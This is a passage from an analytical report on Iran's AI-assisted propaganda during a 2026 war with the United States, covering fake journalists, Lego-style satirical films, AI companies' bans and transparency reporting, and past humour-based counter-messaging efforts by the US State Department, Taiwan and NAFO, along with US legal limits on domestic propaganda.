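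Exposure had some effect. OpenAI banned the accounts, and Middle East Monitor took down the fake authors' pages, though the Daily Kos posts were still up when NPR reported on the case. OpenAI couldn't identify the operators, but thought they looked like a commercial firm working for a client. Editors could act without knowing who the client was because they had believed the authors were real people.

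The exposure also came late. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), one of the seven, "Michael Harrison", had attracted attention in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. The network was still placing articles seven months later.

### The tools behind the Lego-style films

Nobody has publicly identified the software that Explosive Media uses. 404 Media wrote in March that it didn't know which tools the makers used. A member of the group later described the process to The Verge, and AIChief's *Iranian Lego AI creators credit 'heart' for viral success* is a rewrite of that interview. The member said the group has about ten people. The team starts with a script, uses it to generate footage and a song, then combines them in editing software. One film has an AI-generated vocal that sounds like the American rapper Macklemore.

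The NUS Middle East Institute attributes Iran's satire in general to "simple, off‑the‑shelf AI models and consumer apps", but doesn't name any or explain how it knows. Emma Briant told the BBC that Iran and others were using tools trained largely on Western data. The films' command of American culture is weak evidence that they were made with Western models, though, because Chinese developers also train their models on a lot of Western material.

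Google puts an invisible watermark called SynthID in everything people make with its AI tools. In April, Annie Lab (2026), a fact-checking project at the University of Hong Kong, used it to confirm that supposed footage of the war came from Google's video model. Nobody appears to have published the same test on an Explosive Media film. A positive result would show that the group used Google's tools, but a negative one would leave open whether it had used another company's model or damaged the watermark while editing.

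Google could probably learn more about the group than any outsider, since it owns both YouTube and a leading video model. YouTube banned the group's channel, but Google hasn't said whether it looked for the group among its AI users. Combs reported in early May that the YouTube ban was the only repercussion the group had faced, and no AI company has announced any action against it since. Microsoft traced Legoism, a separate channel, so at least one American technology company was investigating films of this kind.

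Any one company might find only part of an influence campaign. OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. Explosive Media could have written a script with one company's model, generated the footage with another's and bought the song from a third. The company whose model wrote the script would see only a few jokes about Trump, similar to those its American customers request every day.

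### Cutting off the makers

OpenAI's rules would probably have allowed it to ban Explosive Media, which at first hid that it had a government customer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence as deception that hides the operators' identity or intentions. That definition wouldn't cover embassy jokes such as "We've lost the keys", even if a chatbot had written them.

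The company would find it harder to identify the group than to ban it. A request for a plastic figure of the president crying over a taco could come from Iran or the United States, so the company would need other evidence, such as Persian prompts, suspicious logins or a match with a published film. Blocking such requests based on their content would mostly affect American satirists.

Banned users also come back. OpenAI first shut down STORM-2035's accounts in August 2024, and by June 2025 it was banning operators who had returned. They had used the earlier accounts to produce material for X, Instagram and several websites, but used the new ones only for X. The ban may have made the operators less ambitious, but OpenAI thought they were trying harder to keep their different lines of work separate, which would make the rest of the network more difficult to find.

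Without American tools, Explosive Media could still have paid for a Chinese video service or used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers without a company seeing the prompts. Alibaba and Tencent had released open-weight video models by early 2025. OpenAI has reported that China's covert operations favour locally run Chinese models, though the two groups it exposed in June were using ChatGPT. People evidently prefer American tools when they can get them, but they wouldn't necessarily stop work without them.

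Iran's internet restrictions make a local model more attractive. A studio running its own model would need a connection only to upload its work, but it would also need powerful computer chips.

A well-timed ban could still have disrupted video production. The ceasefire film was nearly finished when Trump made his announcement, and a group that had just lost its video generator might not have released a film while the announcement was still news. It would then have had time to find another generator before the next threat or deadline. A ban would not have stopped Iran's embassies, because most of their best lines were a sentence long and needed no AI.

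### What a standard report would add

Brandt asked in June for "more systematic public reporting" but didn't specify what companies should include. For the Lego films, the most useful addition would be a statement of what each company had looked for and failed to find. Silence from an AI company could mean that Explosive Media never used its models, that the company failed to notice the use, or that it noticed and chose not to publish. The appropriate response depends on which is true, because American companies can at least inconvenience the group if it relies on their video tools but can do nothing if it runs a Chinese model in Tehran.

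A standard should therefore cover companies that sell video and music generators, as well as chatbot developers. It could require them to report how many accounts they banned, when they discovered each operation, what kinds of material it made and how confident they are about who ran it. With a shared list of false names, companies could easily have warned editors about "Michael Harrison" in the spring.

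Common rules would also limit companies' freedom to choose the cases that suit them. One of the two campaigns in OpenAI's June report blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other was linked to accounts making false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI needs data centres and has an interest in protecting its reputation. It acknowledged that the first campaign exploited real public concerns and that neither got much attention, and it rated the activity 1. But readers could easily conclude that opposition to data centres was a Chinese plot. They could better judge the importance of such a case if they knew how many others the company had found and left out.

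Requiring the reports could be difficult in the United States. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring large platforms to report how they defined and policed categories such as disinformation and foreign political interference. Congress might avoid that problem by asking for counts and dates, which don't force a company to take a position on what qualifies as disinformation. It would also have to avoid requiring details that would teach operators how to avoid detection, which the Iranian who rewrote ChatGPT's articles was apparently already trying to do.

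## Proposals to answer faster and with humour

An embassy can learn from a threat report who is behind a campaign, but not what to post in reply. Several think tanks addressed this problem in 2026, and most advised Washington to respond sooner. CSIS, which had also studied suspected Iranian accounts on Bluesky, proposed the most detailed timetable. In May, Brandt suggested clever, shareable replies. That proposal got less attention, although the State Department, Taiwan's government and thousands of volunteers had all tried humour against propaganda before.

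### The CSIS timetable

CSIS's *How to Lose an Information War in 10 Days* recommends that the government prepare before any fighting starts. The government would restore its public diplomacy and overseas broadcasting, and give embassies' digital teams more power to act. It would also set up a standing information warfare task force in each combatant command, a headquarters that runs American operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace. Each task force would bring together people who often work apart, including psychological operations officers and public affairs officers, who deal with the press. Ideally, the State Department and other agencies would also send staff, so that the task force could act in real time without waiting for outside approval.

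CSIS thinks that "speed matters more than polish" in the first 24 hours of a war. It proposes that officials release verified images, declassify selected intelligence, expose hostile networks and explain in plain language why the country is fighting. They would adapt this material to each platform and find credible people to deliver it, because a press conference isn't enough. During the first week, a single team would measure which narratives were spreading, and commanders and civilian leaders would adjust their messages based on its findings.

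In an FDD brief from March, Siskind and Chernin (2026) also asked technology companies to strengthen content moderation and the government to reinvest in its own institutions. The Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank, complained in *Tehran speaks to our electorates better than our politicians do* that Western governments communicate "as if they are drafting committee minutes", and proposed rapid-response teams and diplomats who could reply in real time. In *Iran is winning the social media war* (2026), South Africa's Mail & Guardian described Iranian embassies responding within minutes, a speed that Western responders would have had to match.

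### False battle claims and jokes

The plan works best against false battle claims. A dated photograph of the USS Abraham Lincoln at sea would have rebutted the video of it burning. Iranian state-linked outlets also spread a claim of more than 650 American casualties, which the Pentagon could have countered with its own figures if people believed them.

The quick release of intelligence has a precedent. Western governments published intelligence in bulk for the first time around Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to International Policy Digest. In February 2026 the United States was planning its own attack rather than warning of another country's, so it had more control over the timing than in 2022 and could have prepared its images and explanations in advance.

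Answering fast is dangerous when the facts are unclear, as they were after the missile strike on the school in Minab. On the first day, an honest spokesperson could have said little more than that the military was investigating. Even a week later, Trump blamed Iran for the strike, which investigators soon traced to an American missile. CSIS also writes that "credibility is combat power", and a fast answer about Minab would have put that credibility at risk. Even a correct denial can soon be out of date. CSIS counts the shootdown of an F-15 among Iran's early falsehoods, but Iran did shoot one down on 3 April.

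The CSIS plan would help much less against satire such as "We've lost the keys", which the US can't counter with verified images and declassified intelligence. The task forces would presumably have stayed at work, but the plan's most specific instructions cover the days before the satire took off. Explosive Media released its first English-language film on the eighth day of the war, and the embassies' posts peaked in the sixth week.

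Two parts of the plan would still have helped. The measuring team could have told diplomats which jokes were spreading in their countries and which they could safely ignore. A plain explanation of the war might also have weakened the mockery somewhat, since an ultimatum looks more ridiculous when nobody knows its purpose. CSIS doesn't discuss whether officials should tell their own jokes.

### "Think Again Turn Away"

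The State Department's own attempt at mockery went badly. In December 2013 its Center for Strategic Counterterrorism Communications, the forerunner of the GEC, launched Think Again Turn Away, an English-language campaign on Facebook and Twitter, to "expose the facts about terrorists and their propaganda" (BuzzFeed News, *State Department's Terrorist Trolling Team Releases Graphic Anti-ISIS Video*, 2014).

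The video in that headline was a parody of a recruitment advertisement. It invited viewers to "ISIS Land", where travel was cheap because they wouldn't need a return ticket, and it used Islamic State's own footage of beheadings and crucifixions. Reason (2014) reported that it had passed 500,000 views by 8 September. The video had been on YouTube for several weeks before journalists noticed it, so news coverage probably brought in many of those viewers. The view count didn't show whether any potential recruits had seen the video or stayed at home as a result.

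The daily posts were worse. *Think Again, Turn Away from Lousy Public Diplomacy* (2015), by MERIP, a research group critical of US policy in the Middle East, found that the campaign's page on the question-and-answer site Ask.fm had 40 likes. When asked about its favourite ice cream, the account posted images of desserts covered in the American flag. When somebody suggested that drone strikes and support for Israel were driving people to extremism, it called the jihadists liars. It also repeated atrocity stories that others had already debunked, even though the campaign was devoted to facts.

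The State Department's campaign relied on a weak ally and gave its opponents material for ridicule. It quoted Saudi clerics who condemned Islamic State, although jihadist sympathisers despised the Saudi religious establishment. Islamic State was notorious for enslaving women, but women in its territory could still mock Saudi Arabia, which didn't allow women to drive at the time. They responded with pictures of their cars and driving licences, captioned "Jealous, Saudi women?"

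Vice reported that the *Think Again Turn Away* campaign's account posted photographs of dead Islamic State fighters and then deleted them. Evidently someone could publish the pictures before anyone had thought hard about them, so slow approval was not the campaign's main problem.

In late 2015 six outside marketing experts, some of them from Google and Twitter, reviewed the State Department's online work. They questioned whether the government should be running such a programme and had particular doubts about messages under the department's seal, according to The Verge Today (2015). The GEC then turned to former Islamic State fighters, who could speak about the group from experience, as American officials could not. The released memo *GEC's Anti-Recruitment Campaign* (State Department, 2019) describes a month of material about the fighters' experiences, planned for September 2016, for the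 GEC and its partners to distribute.

### Taiwan's "humor over rumor"

Taiwan's government has had a better experience with official humour, though for a different purpose. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, called the practice "humor over rumor". Each ministry had a team of five people with different skills, compared in Tang (2019) and later interviews to a group of stand-up comedians. When a false story began to trend, the team had to publish something funny within two hours, and by December 2019 it usually took less than an hour.

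Tang's standard example began with a rumour that the government would punish people for perming their hair too often. The premier, Su Tseng-chang, answered with a photograph of himself as a young man with a full head of hair. "I may be bald now," it read, but he would not punish people who had hair. Small print gave the source of the rumour, a new labelling rule for hair products that would take effect in 2021. A second picture showed Su bald, with a warning that anyone who permed their hair several times a week could end up like him.

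The reply had a strict format so that people could read it on a phone and pass it on. In 2019 the rules were a title under 20 characters, a body under 200 and at least two images. Tang later described a version with two pictures within two hours, each with fewer than 200 characters. The teams also avoided calling the rumour vicious or harmful. Tang thought that such "slapping the face" only hardened the beliefs of people who had shared it.

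In a 2019 interview with the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ's *Q&A*), Tang likened this counter-messaging to a vaccine and presented it as an alternative to censorship. Tang has also said that the jokes spread further than the rumours, and that people who see both on the same day tend to remember the joy instead of the outrage. Those claims are plausible, but they come from the minister responsible for the policy. After Taiwan's January 2024 election, the main evidence Tang cited was a fall in how much supporters of rival parties disliked one another. Such a fall is unusual after an election, but Tang gave the first credit to warning people about manipulation in advance. The figure can't be used to separate the effect of a joke from everything else in the campaign. In IORG's *Taiwan Counters FIMI*, Taiwanese researchers were still asking for transparent ways to evaluate the government's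 measures.

Su's joke worked as a correction because there was a rumour to correct. The same method would have suited the false claim that the carrier Abraham Lincoln was burning. A sailor could have filmed an ordinary lunch on board, with a caption saying that the only thing on fire was the chili, and viewers would have learned that the ship was fine. Iran's satire, however, contained no rumour to correct.

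### The volunteers of NAFO

The closest match to Iran's style came from volunteers who supported Ukraine. The North Atlantic Fella Organization, or NAFO, began in May 2022 with a tweet by the artist Kamil Dyszewski, who put a Shiba Inu dog into pictures of the war. Anyone could join by adopting a cartoon dog as a profile picture. *(Con)Trolling the Russian Information Warfare Efforts* (Ceuca, 2026) describes NAFO as having no membership list, hierarchy or central command. Its members, called "fellas", swamped posts by Russian officials with sarcastic replies.

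NAFO became famous in June 2022, when the Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov argued online with its cartoon-dog accounts. He had tried to justify the invasion of Ukraine by accusing the country of shelling civilians in the Donbas. His complaint to one account, "you pronounced this nonsense", became a catchphrase for dismissing Russian claims. One of NAFO's founders later said that "the moment somebody's replying to a cartoon dog online, they've lost". By that reasoning, the State Department would have made Ulyanov's mistake if it had argued with a Lego figure.

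Ivana Stradner, the FDD analyst who wanted American diplomats on Telegram, was a member of the movement. In DW's *Ukraine's info warriors battling Russian trolls* (2022), she said the West had until then done little with "offensive information operations". Adam Kinzinger, who blamed the closed offices for Iran's success, publicly praised the movement while in Congress.

NAFO's fundraising is the firmest evidence that it achieved something. Supporters who donated to Ukrainian causes received a custom cartoon dog in return, and journalists estimated that the group's fundraising and merchandise had raised more than $1 million by mid-2022. It is much harder to tell whether NAFO changed anybody's mind about the war. Munk, Mahoney and colleagues, in *The complex web in memetic warfare*, collected 255 survey responses from members and sympathisers, and interviewed 18 of them along with 21 Ukrainian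 civilians. Three-quarters of the members agreed that memes could have significant political consequences, roughly as one would expect from people who make them. Eleven of the 21 Ukrainians interviewed had never heard of NAFO.

Some of the Ukrainians said that jokes from foreigners raised their spirits during attacks, but that is a different benefit from persuading a neutral audience. Munk and colleagues recommended better tools for tracing memes so that researchers could learn when memes influence opinions, which their own study didn't try to measure.

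### Speaker, underdog and approval

| | Who spoke | What the humour answered | Freedom to post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Again Turn Away | The US State Department | Islamic State recruitment | Staff argued with users directly |
| Humor over rumor | Taiwanese ministries | False rumours | A five-person team, one to two hours |
| NAFO | Volunteers, many anonymous | Russian officials and their supporters | No approval needed |
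| US embassies, spring 2026 | American diplomats | Iranian jokes and claims | Reportedly, mostly messages already approved in Washington |

The embassies had the least freedom of the four, so a small team with permission to post within an hour would have been an obvious improvement. But the team would also have needed talent, since the State Department's earlier staff had used their freedom to post flag-covered ice cream. A film would also take longer than a one-line reply. Explosive Media's spokesperson said the group could make a two-minute video in about 24 hours if it worked full time, according to Small Wars Journal, and it didn't have to clear a script with government lawyers.

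Ukraine and Taiwan each face a much larger neighbour, so people who root for the weaker side will forgive many of their jokes. The United States lacks that advantage, as Brandt pointed out in June. A stronger party can still use humour. Su was more powerful than the people sharing the rumour, and he got around that problem by making fun of his own baldness. An American diplomat could have tried something similar, but on the day of the lost keys the obvious target was the president's expletive-laden threat, and an ambassador could not mock the president as easily as Su could mock himself.

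Washington couldn't simply have recruited volunteers. NAFO's rise was "wholly organic", according to The Hill's *Can the West create a NAFO that’s built to last beyond Ukraine?*, and its members were angry about an invasion. In the spring of 2026 most Americans opposed the war with Iran, so no comparable crowd was waiting to defend it. Secretly paying people to pose as one would have been the kind of covert campaign that Brandt rejects. Even real enthusiasm is hard to sustain. *NAFO’s Fellas Must Evolve*, from CEPA, a think tank sympathetic to the group, was already warning that NAFO could fade.

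The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), drew four lessons from the spring for middle powers, and they apply to Washington too:

- Decide whom you are trying to persuade, and why.
- Study that audience, rather than only drafting messages for it.
- Work out whether a campaign is coordinated or spontaneous before responding to it.
- Test messages on people whose trust you can't afford to lose, such as veterans and military families.

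Following the fourth lesson would have spared the White House some of the anger over its war videos. A government could do so and still meet a one-hour deadline by testing the general approach in peacetime and leaving individual posts to the team. The third lesson matters more for hidden networks than for embassies. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Iran's foreign ministry was supplying its embassies with themes or diplomats were just competing to be funny. An American embassy could have answered without knowing, because every post carried the Iranian embassy's name. The first lesson is the hardest for the US government to follow, because the law treats foreign and American audiences differently.

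### The legal limits on persuading Americans

The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 is the basis for much of the State Department's public diplomacy. Congress later barred the department from distributing its foreign programme material inside the United States, then relaxed that ban in an amendment passed in 2012. Americans may now see the material, but the department and the agency that runs Voice of America still may not use their public diplomacy or broadcasting money "to influence public opinion in the United States".

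The amended law also protects messages that reach Americans incidentally. A US embassy can therefore joke in English on X for a South African audience even though Americans will read the post. It can also explain American policy to reporters, but it cannot design a public diplomacy campaign to make Americans like the war. This makes the Lego films awkward to answer, since Explosive Media made them largely for Western viewers. The department could answer them for people in Jakarta or Harare, but it would need to be able to show that they were the intended audience.

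A separate ban applies to the Pentagon. In 2009, after the New York Times revealed that the department had been cultivating retired officers who worked as television analysts, Congress prohibited it from spending money on "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" without specific authorisation. The law doesn't define propaganda, but the Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal spending for Congress, has read similar bans as covering messages that conceal the government's role, exaggerate an agency's importance or serve a purely partisan purpose. On that reading, the military can openly release strike footage or correct a false casualty figure, but it couldn't secretly pay American influencers to make jokes about Iran. Another law bars the CIA and other agencies from covert action intended to influence American public opinion.

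CSIS wants officials to explain a war to both domestic and foreign audiences while respecting the "distinct legal authorities" of public affairs, cyber, intelligence and PSYOP staff. That would be difficult in a task force that combined them all. If the measuring team reported that a joke about Epstein or fuel prices was popular in Ohio, the task force's PSYOP officers could not respond to it there. A public affairs officer could give Americans the facts about the war but should not defend the president over Epstein.

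The Smith-Mundt limit doesn't apply to the White House, and the Pentagon's ban covers only the Pentagon's money. Federal spending laws also contain a broader ban on unauthorised propaganda, but presidents and their staff have wide freedom to argue openly for their policies. The White House therefore had more legal room than any other part of the government to answer Iran in front of Americans, and it used that room for *Call of Duty* clips.

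### The case for not replying

Replying to a joke can spread it further. Major news organisations covered the Lego films as novelties as much as propaganda, and Small Wars Journal concluded that the coverage almost certainly brought them more attention. An official American response to one of the films would also have been news, and journalists would have had to describe the film again to explain the response. Brandt's warning about looking intimidated by plastic toys also suggests that replying could backfire.

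Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch raised a different objection in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes*. He feared "a ramping up of the rhetoric of war as a game", and argued that if war doesn't seem real, the result could be more conflict and more harm to civilians. He was worried about both countries' videos. A funnier American campaign would have won more attention than the White House's clips, but it would not have reduced that danger.

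The messages may not have been the problem. *Unpowerful Propaganda*, a study of Russia's failed information campaigns in the Baltic states and Poland, found that audiences easily dismiss propaganda that contradicts what they can see for themselves. Some of Iran's wilder claims might therefore have failed without an American response, but the finding applies to American claims too. CSIS cites an estimate that 69% of Americans were concerned about higher fuel prices from the war, and drivers could judge a video about total victory against what they paid for fuel, even if they had seen no Iranian propaganda.

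CSIS admits that American leaders "struggled to make a compelling case for the war". It proposes explaining the war's purpose, but officials would first have to agree on one, and Trump and his cabinet kept changing theirs. A quicker team would have published each new reason sooner, including those that contradicted earlier ones. An RSIS commentary from Singapore adds that lost credibility is extremely hard for a government to restore. Better communication could have helped with people who hadn't heard the American argument, but not with those who had heard several versions and believed none of them.

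Leaving the jokes unanswered also has drawbacks. Alexios Mantzarlis, a former director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told the Reuters Institute that most people scroll past AI-generated material quickly and that it "just sticks around in the back of their mind". If he is right, unanswered jokes could slowly affect how people abroad see the United States, even if no single film persuades anyone. He proposed that platforms stop pushing visibly fake state propaganda at everyone, even where it breaks no rule, which they could do without any government replying to the jokes.

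An embassy can also ignore a joke and still address its subject. A diplomat in Harare, for example, could have argued for open shipping without mentioning Iran's joke about missing keys. Films that mix satire with factual claims need more care. An official who ignored the Lego Trump would still have had to decide whether to answer a film's story about a captured airman, and would have needed someone to watch the films closely enough to notice it.
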